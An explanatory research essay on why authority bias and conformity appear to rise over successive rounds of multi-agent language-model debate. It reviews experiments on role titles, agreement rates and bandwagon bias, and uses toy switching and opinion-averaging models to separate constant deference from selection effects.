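# Why authority bias rises over successive rounds of discussion between language model agents

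## How agents deliberate, and what could make them defer more

In multi-agent deliberation, several language model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each agent is a large language model running under its own prompt, which often gives it a name or a profession. Most researchers call the procedure multi-agent debate. They hope the agents will catch mistakes that a single model would miss, and have tried it on mathematics, medicine, program code and fake news detection, among other tasks. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of it, the earliest from 2023.

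When agents disagree, they may settle the matter by rank or by majority instead of going back to the evidence, as discussion is meant to make them do. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six medical systems and found authority bias in 35% of first-round syntheses and 69% of third-round ones. Authority bias means giving a claim more weight than its evidence warrants because of the speaker's role. More discussion should bring more checking, so the rise needs an explanation, starting with what the agents read.

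### One question, three rounds

In an invented case, a 40-year-old man has sudden pain in his right side that runs down to the groin. His urine contains blood, and an ultrasound report describes his appendix as normal. Three agents, named Radiologist, Internist and Surgeon, are given these details and asked whether the cause is (A) appendicitis or (B) a stone in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder.

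In round 1, each agent reads only the case and its own role prompt, then writes an answer with a short explanation. The Internist and the Surgeon answer B, citing the blood in the urine. The Radiologist answers A, claiming that the ultrasound shows an inflamed appendix, which the case text contradicts.

A fourth agent, the synthesizer, merges the three messages into one report. Suppose it writes that opinions differ, but that the Radiologist has read the scan and the team therefore leans towards A. In round 2, each agent rereads the case along with this report and writes a revised answer. The Internist switches to A, while the Surgeon keeps B. The synthesizer's second report lists two votes for A and again gives the Radiologist's reading as the reason. In round 3, the Surgeon also switches, all three agree, and the procedure stops on the wrong answer without any agent having quoted the line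 about the normal appendix.

MedAgents, one of the six systems in the audit, roughly follows this design. Its synthesizer writes a report and the expert agents review it, repeating until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. A separate decision-maker then gives the final answer. ColaCare works in much the same way. In Multi-Agent Conversation, a supervisor decides whether the experts have reached a consensus and starts another round if they have not. ReConcile has no synthesizer. Its agents read one another's grouped answers and explanations, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence decides the final answer.

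The wider literature calls these central agents judges if they pick a winner or declare a consensus, and summarizers if they condense what the others wrote. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4% of the 151 designs they counted and a summarizer in 21.9%. The 35% and 69% figures describe what synthesizers wrote, and a synthesizer can defer to the Radiologist's title even if the Internist and the Surgeon never change their positions.

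### What each agent gets to see

Whatever an agent writes in a given round depends on what the system puts into its prompt. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets this out as a formula for a debate of three answer rounds. In words, from round 2 onwards:

message of agent *i* in round *t* = model (question; prompt of *i*; history of *i* up to round *t* − 1; other agents' messages from round *t* − 1)

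The prompt in that study describes the agent's relations to the other agents. The history is the agent's own accumulated dialogue, so the agent's input gets longer with every round.

Other designs do not show agents the full history of the discussion. In the conventional procedure, as *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) describes it, agents first answer alone, and in each later round they read only the answers that all agents gave in the previous round. The debate ends with a majority vote. In round 3 of the example, the Surgeon would then see that the Internist now says A, but not that the Internist said B at the start, so the Surgeon would lose a reason to ask why the Internist changed its answer.

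Growing prompts are nevertheless common. In 94.7% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, an agent's memory covers only the current debate, and developers usually implement this by adding earlier arguments to the prompt at each step. In 86.1% of the designs, agents pass messages to each other word for word.

Summarizing earlier rounds is the obvious way to save space. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) includes a variant that replaces the raw transcript of those rounds with a model-written summary. The summary is shorter, but it also highlights where the agents agree and disagree, which makes the number of agents on each side more noticeable. Testing whether length alone does harm would require a comparison that changes only the length.

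Speaking order is another difference. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes several arrangements in ChatEval, a framework in which agents debate the quality of texts. Agents can speak one by one in a fixed order, each reading what the others have just said, or they can all write at the same time, which removes the effect of order. Another version adds a summarizer and puts its summary into every agent's chat history. If the Radiologist speaks first in a one-by-one debate, the Surgeon's first answer is no longer independent, and some of the deference happens before anyone starts measuring it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024) limits what agents see much further, testing a "report" arrangement in which two of the agents never exchange messages and only a central agent has all the information.

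### Authority, conformity and justified trust

Zhu and colleagues look for authority bias in the synthesizer's reasoning, so agreement with the Radiologist does not count by itself. A language model auditor flags a case when the synthesizer treats the speaker's role as sufficient justification and does not check the image or the case text. Their definition also includes a preference for long answers full of jargon, which has more to do with style than with rank.

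Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, count answers instead. They pair an ordinary agent with one that has an authoritative title, and define authority bias as the ordinary agent agreeing with the titled agent's first verdict more often later in the conversation than at the start. This is easier to measure, but it also counts agents persuaded by a good argument. They therefore ran a second experiment that kept the conversation fixed and changed only the title given to the other agent.

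Conformity is changing an answer towards that of peers because they hold it, whatever their rank. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, the lone subject spoke just after "a group of equals" had given a wrong judgement. In the invented case, the Surgeon's switch in round 3 may be conformity, since two of the three agents had by then settled on A. The Internist's switch in round 2 is harder to explain that way, because the Internist left the majority to join a single agent with the authoritative title. Cases in which the authority stands alone are therefore the most informative for separating authority bias from conformity.

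An agent that switches to a peer's answer might have changed its answer even without seeing any peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a switch as conformity only if the agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone, in a run that serves as a reflection control, but adopts a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose. Such a switch can correct a mistake or introduce one, so conformity in this sense doesn't indicate whether the answer improved.

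Deferring to a particular speaker can be reasonable. If only the Radiologist had received the ultrasound images, while the other two agents had a one-line description, the Internist would be right to give the Radiologist's reading extra weight. A good track record would also justify some deference if the others knew of it. A job title alone provides neither better information nor a track record. In the audit, every agent within a system ran on the same model, so "Radiologist" and "Surgeon" differed only in their prompts. A role prompt could still steer a model towards the details that a specialist would look for, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents failed to produce such specialist reasoning in 42.73% of the cases checked for it.

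Psychologists had faced the same problem in studying people. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished informational influence, which leads a person to accept what another says "as evidence about reality", from normative influence, which leads a person to conform to what others expect. Students judged the lengths of lines after hearing unanimous wrong answers. Among those who had not first written down their own judgement, students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction, compared with 5.92 for students who pressed a button behind a partition. When the experimenters offered prizes to the most accurate groups, the average behind the partition rose to 12.47.

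Hao and colleagues compare this distinction to two of their own conditions, in which agents see either only their peers' answers or the answers with reasons. The parallel is loose because agreement among several peers is some evidence even without reasons, a point Deutsch and Gerard made about Asch's experiment. Following a majority that gives no reasons therefore doesn't show that an agent has anything like a wish to fit in.

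John French and Bertram Raven's classic *The Bases of Social Power* (1959) sorts power by its source. Choi and colleagues take three of its five types and assign role names to each. Legitimate power comes from formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management), referent power from personal appeal or respect (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor), and expert power from specialised knowledge or skill (Specialist, Expert, Attorney). Classing Supervisor under referent power is debatable, since a supervisor surely holds a formal position. The Radiologist in the example has expert power, or at least an expert's title. Expert power is the type closest to justified trust, and therefore the hardest to distinguish from it.

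### Three proposed causes

Conformity may explain why the Surgeon wrote B twice and then A. It is almost enough on its own to predict that authority bias rises over rounds, because every agent that switches enlarges the majority that the next one faces. When the Internist switched, a vote of two to one for B became two to one for A, and the Surgeon went from being in the majority to being the only vote for B.

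Another explanation is context accumulation, in which each round of discussion is added to the prompt an agent reads. By round 3, the prompt contains one sentence about a normal appendix and several restatements of the claim that it is inflamed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later agents may respond to the accumulated dialogue instead of the original case evidence. This explanation also predicts that authority bias will rise over successive rounds, because the transcript keeps getting longer.

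Role labels are the third possible cause. Agents may give a claim about a scan more weight when it comes from an agent labelled "Radiologist". The label could also make that agent hold its position more stubbornly, so that the others drift towards it. Because the label stays the same in every round, it can explain why agents defer and to whom, but it can't explain on its own why they defer more as the rounds go by. The increase would also require one of the other two causes, for example a synthesizer that repeats "the Radiologist has read the scan" in each report, so that the repetitions build up in the transcript.

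Experimenters can remove each ingredient in turn, and the three explanations then predict different things.

| Proposed cause | Remove the role labels | Shorten the transcript | Hide the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The rise remains, but agents move towards the majority, whoever is in it | Little changes as long as the latest answers stay visible | The rise disappears, except for changes that agents also make when reconsidering alone |
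| Context accumulation | The rise remains, in favour of whatever the transcript repeats most | The rise shrinks or flattens | Agents may still lose track of the evidence as their own notes pile up, but with no pull towards the authority |
| Role labels | The authority's extra pull disappears in every round | The pull remains as long as the label stays visible | The pull disappears, because agents have no authority's answer to follow |

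Hiding the peers shows how much of the change depends on other agents, but it removes the majority and the authority together, so it cannot show which one mattered. Removing the labels separates the two, provided that the authority and the majority disagree in enough cases. Shortening the transcript works only if the evidence and the latest answers stay in place, for the same reason that summaries are a poor test. The causes can also combine, so removing any one of them might reduce authority bias without stopping it from rising over successive rounds.

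Measured authority bias can also rise because the set of cases changes between rounds. If a system stops discussing a case once the agents agree, only the unsettled cases reach round 3. The measure can rise even if the agents' tendency to defer stays constant. If agents switch to the authority's answer at the same rate in every round and seldom switch back, they will side with the authority more often by the end.

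## Panels that judge texts: an early jump, then a plateau

If agents become more deferential as a discussion continues, their agreement with an authority should keep rising with each round. Choi and colleagues had pairs of agents hold fairly long discussions about which of two texts was better, and collected verdicts from the same agent at several points. Agreement with the authority jumped early and then stayed almost level for the rest of the conversation.

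### Twelve turns with an authority

The experiment uses ChatEval with only two agents. One is named General Public, and the other has one of nine authoritative titles, such as Judge or Attorney. General Public speaks first, and the two alternate for twelve turns. A round is one turn from each agent, so turn 4 completes the second round and turn 12 the sixth.

Apart from the title, both agents get the same role description. It describes them as referees who are "looking for updates on the investigation" and should think critically by themselves. The mention of an investigation is left over from ChatEval's original prompt and makes little sense here. The prompt doesn't give the Expert any expertise or instruct General Public to defer to the Expert.

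Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a task that seldom has a right answer. On a mathematics problem, two agents may agree because both have found the solution, which looks the same from the outside as deference. But when there is no right answer, nobody can say whether General Public was right to change its mind, so the experiment measures influence without showing whether that influence was unwarranted. Two agents running on the same model may also prefer the same texts, and so converge for reasons unrelated to titles.

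The researchers collect verdicts separately from the conversation. At set points, an agent scores both texts out of ten, and the higher score decides its verdict. Equal scores count as a neutral verdict, or tie. The scores never enter the chat log, so they can't affect what the agents write next. The agreement rate is then:

A(*t*) = share of cases in which General Public's verdict after turn *t* matches the authority's verdict after turn 2

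Choi and colleagues calculate it for turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. At turn 1, General Public has read nothing from the other agent, so A(1) is the baseline. The authority's verdict after turn 2 remains the reference even if the authority later changes it.

Two agents will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

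Kappa is 1 when the agents always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, given how often each gives each verdict. In one set of conversations, a General Public agent and an Attorney agent chose among three verdicts. At turn 1 they agreed in 38.3% of cases, about what chance would produce (kappa 0.01). By turn 4 they agreed in 56.7% of cases, and kappa was 0.40.

The pairs of texts came from two datasets, 80 from FairEval and 60 from Topical-Chat. Choi and colleagues tried five models but kept only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, because only these two finished every conversation without repeating themselves. Taking the average over the nine titles gives these agreement rates, in per cent:

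| Model and dataset | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 67.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 47.2 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 81.9 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 89.4 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

Agreement rose 6 to 14 points by turn 4. Over the next eight turns, every average stayed within 1.4 points of its turn 4 level.

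The jump is weak evidence that deference builds up, because turn 1 comes before the authority has written anything. It reflects General Public's first encounter with another view. Growth over successive rounds would appear between turn 4 and turn 12, where there is hardly any. In the medical audit, by contrast, authority bias nearly doubled between the first synthesis and the third, even though the experts had already contributed before the first.

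A conversation between two agents has no majority that grows as agents switch and no synthesizer that repeats the authority's claim in every report, either of which could drive such a rise. Its transcript does grow, but agreement did not rise when conversations went from four messages to twelve. This is some evidence that accumulating context is not enough to cause the rise, at least in conversations this short, though the evidence would be stronger if agreement had had more room to rise.

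### Which titles had the most influence

Choi and colleagues conclude that titles based on expertise or personal respect have more influence than titles based on formal position. The average rise from turn 1 to turn 4, in percentage points, bears this out for only one of the two models:

| Model and dataset | Formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management) | Respect (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor) | Expertise (Specialist, Expert, Attorney) |
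|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 11 | 9 | 8 |

(For the first row, the paper's text gives 2.8, 7.5 and 7.2, which differs a little from the averages of its own figures for each title.)

With DeepSeek R1, the three groups are close together, and the formal titles are slightly ahead on Topical-Chat. Each case counts for 1.25 points on FairEval and 1.7 on Topical-Chat, so differences of two or three points reflect a couple of verdicts per title.

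Even GPT-4o's ranking depends heavily on the Judge. On FairEval, General Public agreed with the Judge in 86.3% of cases at turn 1, before reading any of its messages, compared with 60% to 70% for the other titles. Agreement then slipped to 85.0%. The high initial agreement left few cases in which the Judge could show any influence.

### Ties and the ceiling

As the authority, GPT-4o gave a neutral verdict (a tie) in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and dataset, while DeepSeek R1 did so in at most 6%. General Public treated these ties very differently from definite verdicts.

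When a GPT-4o authority called a tie on FairEval, General Public agreed in 8% to 35% of cases at turn 1. By turn 4 it agreed in none, whichever of the nine titles the authority had. On Topical-Chat, agreement with ties fell from 43–64% to 10% or less. When the authority picked one of the texts, agreement rose. On Topical-Chat, it averaged 43% at turn 1 and 93% at turn 4.

Choi and colleagues infer that an authority has to take a clear position to have any influence. That is plausible, but General Public may just stop calling ties after some discussion. It would then agree less with agents that call a tie and more with agents that pick a text, whether or not they are authorities. Deference may still have played a part, since General Public nearly always settled on the text that the authority had picked, but a shared preference for that text would produce the same result.

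Dropping the ties makes the ranking of titles look clearer. Over both datasets, agreement with GPT-4o's definite verdicts rose by an average of 28.7 points for formal titles, 32.3 for titles based on respect and 35.9 for expert titles. The Judge again accounts for much of the smaller rise for formal titles. On FairEval, General Public agreed with 95.8% of the Judge's definite verdicts at both turn 1 and turn 4. Without the Judge, the average rise for formal titles is about 32 points, similar to that for titles based on respect.

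Ties also limit the overall agreement rate. If General Public never shares the authority's ties, the rate can't exceed the share of cases in which the authority picked a text. GPT-4o had roughly reached this limit on FairEval by turn 4, and DeepSeek R1 was close to 100%. When agreement levels off just below the limit, we can't tell whether the tendency to defer has stopped growing.

Agreement had a little more room to rise among GPT-4o's definite verdicts on Topical-Chat, but the average fell slightly, from 93% at turn 4 to 92% at turn 8 and 91% at turn 12. The Mentor had the most room, and its figure rose from 79% at turn 4 to 86% by the end, a gain of three cases. So the ceiling doesn't fully explain the plateau, although most of the data can't be used to test this.

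### Changing only the title

In their second experiment, Choi and colleagues recorded conversations between two General Public agents. They kept the conversations fixed, gave the second agent one of the nine titles, and collected the verdicts again. The table compares a second agent named Expert with one that keeps the name General Public. Each cell gives the percentage agreement at turns 1, 4 and 12.

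| Model and dataset | Second agent: General Public | Second agent: Expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91.3 → 98.8 → 97.5 | 65.0 → 70.0 → 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 71.7 → 75.0 → 73.3 | 56.7 → 51.7 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 93.8 → 98.8 → 98.7 | 85.0 → 98.8 → 100 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 86.7 → 91.7 → 90.0 | 86.7 → 95.0 → 98.3 |

With GPT-4o on FairEval, agreement with the Expert agent rose by 5.0 points, while agreement with a second General Public agent rose by 7.5 points, even though it could rise by at most 8.7. At face value, the Expert title made the agent less persuasive.

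General Public's agreement with the Expert's picks rose more than the overall percentages show, because its agreement on ties fell. The published rates imply that the Expert picked a text in 56 of the 80 cases and called a tie in the other 24. At turn 1, General Public agreed with 47 of the 56 picks and 5 of the 24 ties, or 52 cases (65.0%). At turn 4, it agreed with all 56 picks and none of the ties (70.0%). Agreement could then rise only if General Public went back to calling ties. On Topical-Chat, the same loss of shared ties was large enough that overall agreement with the Expert fell.

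DeepSeek R1 seldom calls ties, so its results are easier to interpret. On FairEval, General Public's agreement with the Expert rose by 13.8 points between turns 1 and 4, while its agreement with a peer with no authority rose by 5.0. Both reached 79 of 80 cases at turn 4, so the difference comes entirely from the Expert's lower agreement at turn 1. Comparing only the rises would make the Expert's influence look nearly three times as large as the peer's.

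Topical-Chat provides a fairer comparison because DeepSeek R1 started from 86.7% there under both names. At turn 12, agreement was 98.3% with the Expert and 90.0% with the second General Public. This is the experiment's best evidence that a title by itself increases agreement. However, the difference is five cases out of 60, and a few ties by the second General Public could explain it. Such ties can't be ruled out because the published tie rates cover only agents with authoritative titles.

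### Does the authority hold firm?

Choi and colleagues infer from the lower starting points that agreement rises because the authority keeps its position and General Public is flexible enough to agree with almost anyone. In their view, General Public does not actively follow the authority.

Part of this reasoning is sound, because at turn 1 General Public has not yet read anything from the second agent, so that agent's title can hardly have affected General Public's verdict. The lower start must come from the titled agent's own verdict after turn 2. After reading the first speaker's message, the second agent usually reaches the same verdict if it is named General Public, but does so less often if it is named Expert. On FairEval with DeepSeek R1, matching verdicts drop from 75 to 68.

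With GPT-4o, though, much of the apparent independence comes from a greater tendency to call ties. The Expert called 24 ties on FairEval. The second General Public can hardly have called more than a few, because agreement with it later reached 98.8%, and GPT-4o's General Public rarely shares a tie by then. With DeepSeek R1, a title did not make the second agent more independent on Topical-Chat. Starting agreement there averaged 88.0% over the nine titles, slightly above the 86.7% for two General Public agents.

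The agreement rate can't show whether the authority holds firm, because it uses only the authority's verdict after turn 2. Testing that claim would require checking whether the authority still holds the same verdict at turns 4, 8 and 12. The second experiment can't test it either, because its messages are fixed whatever title the agent has. It does support the claim about flexibility, since two General Public agents came to agree in almost every FairEval case without any authority present.

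A more direct test would compare General Public's verdicts on the same transcript with and without the title. In the published comparison, the title may change General Public's verdict, but it also changes the authority's verdict, which serves as the reference. When agreement differs between two titles, it is hard to tell which agent changed its verdict.

### Bandwagon bias after the first exchange

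The early jump also appears in judging panels without any authority. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers alone and then debate a critic for three rounds. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree, and the judge could keep or revise its verdict each round. They tested nine pairings of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

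To measure a bias, Ma and colleagues run each case with and without a change that should not affect the verdict. For bandwagon bias, they add a sentence claiming that most people favour one of the answers. For other biases, they swap the order of the answers, make one answer longer, or ask for independent reasoning before the comparison. The consistency rate is the share of cases where the verdict stays the same, so a lower rate indicates more bias.

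Consistency fell after the first exchange for all four changes. The average drop was about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 to 10.0. Neither the second round nor the third changed the average significantly. For example, when GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself on 480 pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench, its consistency under the bandwagon sentence fell from 74.6% to 66.7% in the first round, then rose to 69.2% in the second and 70.4% in the third.

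For bandwagon bias, the first exchange lowered consistency by an average of about 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.0), the smallest drop of the four biases. Bandwagon bias was also the only one for which consistency later recovered by a statistically significant amount, about half a point in round 3 (p = 0.044). Ma and colleagues ran eight such comparisons between later rounds, so one result just under the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be luck.

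Consistency can drop even if judges do not become more attracted to the popular answer. A critic that has to find fault can make a judge change its verdict whether or not the prompt contains the extra sentence, and more frequent changes in both versions of the prompt would also lower the consistency rate. Ma and colleagues did not test authority bias, and the majority in their prompt consists of unnamed people outside the debate. Their results suggest that a first exchange can disturb judgements in general, so an early jump is weak evidence of authority bias in particular.

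Later rounds can still make some difference when one agent doesn't share the bias. Ma and colleagues replaced the critic with a model they had modified internally so that the order of the answers could not influence it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on MT-Bench, consistency after swapping the order was 79.3% for the judge alone and rose slightly with each round, to 81.7%, 82.5% and then 83.1%.

They also tested a set-up without debate, in which a "meta-judge" reads several independent judgements once and either selects one or writes its own. Its consistency was only 1 to 2 points below that of a single judge. A meta-judge that writes its own verdict works much like a synthesizer, so merging independent opinions once seems to add little bias. The experiment did not include the further revisions that follow each report in systems such as MedAgents.

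### Separating roles, rounds and shared scores

Choi and colleagues varied the title but kept the number of turns the same for every pair. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the role prompt and the repeated exchange separately. Its agents score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5, and human raters have scored the same texts. In the main debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge first score a text independently. In each of four further rounds, they read each other's latest scores and reasons, then revise their own. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

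Each comparison removes one part of the setup. A strict judge working alone shows the effect of the role prompt without discussion. Two neutral judges with the same prompt show the effect of the rounds without contrasting roles. In a third variant, the strict and lenient judges read each other's reasons with every number masked. The table averages the results over six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, so lower is better.

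| Set-up | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | – | 4.285 | – |
| One judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 3.935 | 0.682 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 3.672 | 0.884 |
| Two neutral judges, with debate | 3.249 | 0.733 | 3.964 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with debate | 2.900 | 0.935 | 3.831 | 0.813 |
| The same debate with masked scores | 2.767 | 1.040 | 3.667 | 0.994 |

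Most of the damage comes from the role prompt. On the essays, telling a lone judge to be strict lowers its mean score by about 0.6, while a debate between two neutral judges lowers it by about 0.1. Debate with a lenient colleague pulls the scores back up somewhat, but they stay well below those of a single ordinary judge. (For the summaries, the ordinary judge's prompt also contains the word "strict", which may make it a slightly harsher baseline.)

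The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is a clear exception to the averages. A debate between two neutral judges raised its error on the essays from 0.643 to 1.035, which was higher than the error after the strict–lenient debate. Repeated rounds made this model much less accurate even when both judges had the same role.

In the strict–lenient debate, the strict judge influenced the final score more than the lenient judge did. Song and colleagues calculated the average of the scores that a strict judge and a lenient judge gave when working alone. For the essays, this average was 0.334 below the human mean, while the debate ended 0.589 below it. For the summaries, the average was 0.335 below the human mean and the debate ended 0.454 below it.

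The instructions may explain why the strict judge holds firm while the lenient one gives way, although the pattern resembles deference to authority. When revising essay scores, the strict judge is told that it "may raise" a score it set too harshly, while the lenient judge is told that it must lower any high score it gave without evidence. In the summary prompts, the instructions to raise and lower scores are more balanced, and the strict judge's extra influence is about half as large. Strictness is also a way of marking rather than a rank, so the result shows that a role can dominate a debate, but not that status is the reason.

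When Song and colleagues hid the judges' scores from each other, the two judges ended further apart, with the gap on the essays growing from 0.176 to 0.385 points, and the average error increased. One might have expected the opposite, since seeing a peer's score could have pulled judges towards it and made matters worse. Shared scores helped the agents converge, but they don't explain why the strict–lenient debate ended so low.

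The scores only partly fit a plateau. On the essays, the smaller Qwen model's two judges began a full point apart and were within 0.09 of each other after one exchange. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the debate, while the largest Gemma model's stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human mean. Song and colleagues report that errors generally kept growing after the first exchange. They always used four revision rounds, so they can't say how a shorter or longer debate would have ended.

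### People and models on panels of equals

Some of the shift towards one side can happen even when no agent has a special role. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared 507 human participants with language model judges. The judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a scientific or technological claim and decided which side was right. Some then discussed the case in a group. Among people who discussed it with other people, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

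The model panels deliberated for three rounds, and all members had equal standing. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In a system that continues a discussion until everyone agrees, the stopping rule may therefore cause much of the movement towards one answer.

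Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a correct general belief about the topic and others from a false one. In the three-copy panels, minority judges abandoned a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%. In three-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned correct answers less often (18.7%) than wrong ones (25.8%), but this reversal was not statistically significant. The reversal was clear in mixed panels of seven, where judges gave up correct minority answers in 11.1% of cases and wrong ones in 27.8%. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which of the two made judges in the minority more likely to keep correct answers.

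## How agreement can rise while deference stays constant

In the conversations Choi and colleagues recorded, agreement with the authority jumped early and then levelled off. A toy model can produce the same pattern with agents whose tendency to defer never changes.

Suppose many agents each face an authority that never changes its answer. In every round, an agent that disagrees adopts the authority's answer with probability *h*, and an agent that agrees abandons it with probability *b*. If A(*t*) is the share of agents that agree after round *t*, then:

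A(*t* + 1) = A(*t*) × (1 − *b*) + (1 − A(*t*)) × *h*

The first part is the share of agents that already agreed and stayed, and the second is the share that just switched. If 60% agree at the start, with *h* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, the share that agrees is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 after one round and 0.834 after two. It then approaches 0.857.

Agreement stops rising once as many agents leave the authority's answer as adopt it, which happens when the share who agree reaches *h* / (*h* + *b*). The gap to this level shrinks by the same proportion every round (here by 70%), so most of the rise comes early. If 90% had agreed at the start, agreement among the same agents would have fallen, to 87% after one round. Whether agreement rises or falls therefore depends on where it starts as well as on how readily agents defer.

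The same arithmetic can reproduce the rise in the medical audit. Suppose once the auditor flags a case for authority bias, it flags that case in every later round, because each report carries the earlier reasoning forward. If it also flags 31% of the remaining cases each round, the share of flagged cases goes from 35% to 55% and then to 69%. The synthesizer would be no more likely to defer in round 3 than in round 2. This assumes the same cases go through all three rounds, and the two published percentages can't show whether flagged cases stay flagged.

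### Agreement rate and switching rate

The agreement rate counts both agents that have just switched to the authority's answer and agents that already agreed with it. The switching rate is the share of dissenting agents that adopt the authority's answer in the next round. In the model, this rate is *h*, so it stays at 60% while the agreement rate rises.

If agents became more deferential to authority, the switching rate would rise from round to round. It would also have to rise more than it does with an equally firm peer that has no title, since agents might become more willing to follow anyone as a discussion goes on.

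Calculating the switching rate requires each agent's answers in consecutive rounds. Published agreement rates show only how much of the remaining gap closes, after subtracting any agents that move the other way. For example, these are the results for DeepSeek R1 with the Expert on FairEval, in the free conversations:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Expert | 82.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
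| Cases still in disagreement, out of 80 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the previous gap closed | – | 57% | 33% | 0% |

Agreement never fell, but a smaller share of the remaining gap closed in each interval. General Public spoke once between turns 1 and 4 and twice in each later interval, so the slowdown per round is even sharper than it appears in the table. These results don't look like growing deference, though so few cases remained that two verdicts make the difference between 33% of the gap closing and 0%.

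In the invented model, deference stays constant, with *h* at 60% throughout, even though the net share of the gap that closes falls from 45% to 25% and then 10%. The net share falls because, as more agents agree with the authority, more can leave it, and their departures offset a larger part of the switching toward it.

A constant model fits the Expert's results closely. With *h* = 0.76 and *b* = 0.04 for each interval, it predicts agreement in 74.0, 75.6 and 75.9 cases, and the observed numbers are 74, 76 and 76. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit three observations, so the close fit doesn't confirm that deference was constant, but these results give no reason to think it changed.

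The Expert title also looks less influential in the fixed conversations from Choi and colleagues' second experiment when we compare the share of disagreements dropped instead of the rise in agreement. With DeepSeek R1 on FairEval, General Public had on net dropped 11 of its 12 disagreements with the Expert (92%) and 4 of its 5 with the untitled peer (80%) by turn 4. Only one disagreement then remained in each condition, far too few to show whether the switching rate grew afterwards.

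### The agents that are left

The observed switching rate can also fall because the mix of agents that still disagree changes. For example, in a group of 100 agents that disagree with an authority, half might be flexible and switch with probability 0.8 each round, while the other half are stubborn and switch with probability 0.2. For simplicity, no agent switches back.

| Round | Flexible agents still disagreeing | Stubborn agents still disagreeing | Expected switches | Switching rate |
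|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 8 | 24% |

The more flexible agents leave the group of dissenters first, so the average flexibility of the remaining dissenters falls even though no agent has become more resistant. Differences between cases have the same effect. If General Public strongly prefers one of two texts, that case will probably still be a disagreement at turn 8.

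Even if every agent became slightly readier to defer with each round, the switching rate could look flat because stubborn agents would make up a growing share of the remaining dissenters. To detect such a rise, researchers could give the same agents the same dissenting answer after one round in one run and after five rounds in another. Because the agents and cases would match, a higher switching rate after five rounds would be much better evidence that deference had grown.

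### Models in which agents average their opinions

Researchers have studied constant influence for decades with models in which opinions are numbers. In Morris DeGroot's model from 1974, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of the agents it listens to, usually including itself. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back towards the agent's starting opinion in 1990:

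new opinion = *s* × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − *s*) × (starting opinion)

The number *s* is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At *s* = 1 the formula is DeGroot's, and at *s* = 0 the agent never changes its opinion.

Suppose an authority stays at 1 while another agent starts at 0 and gives the authority's opinion a weight of 0.4. In DeGroot's model, the second agent moves to 0.40, 0.64 and 0.78 in the first three rounds, and approaches 1. With a susceptibility of 0.8, it moves to 0.32, 0.47 and 0.55, and levels off at about 0.62. The weights stay the same in both cases. DeGroot's version of this example uses the same equation as the invented model, with *h* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.

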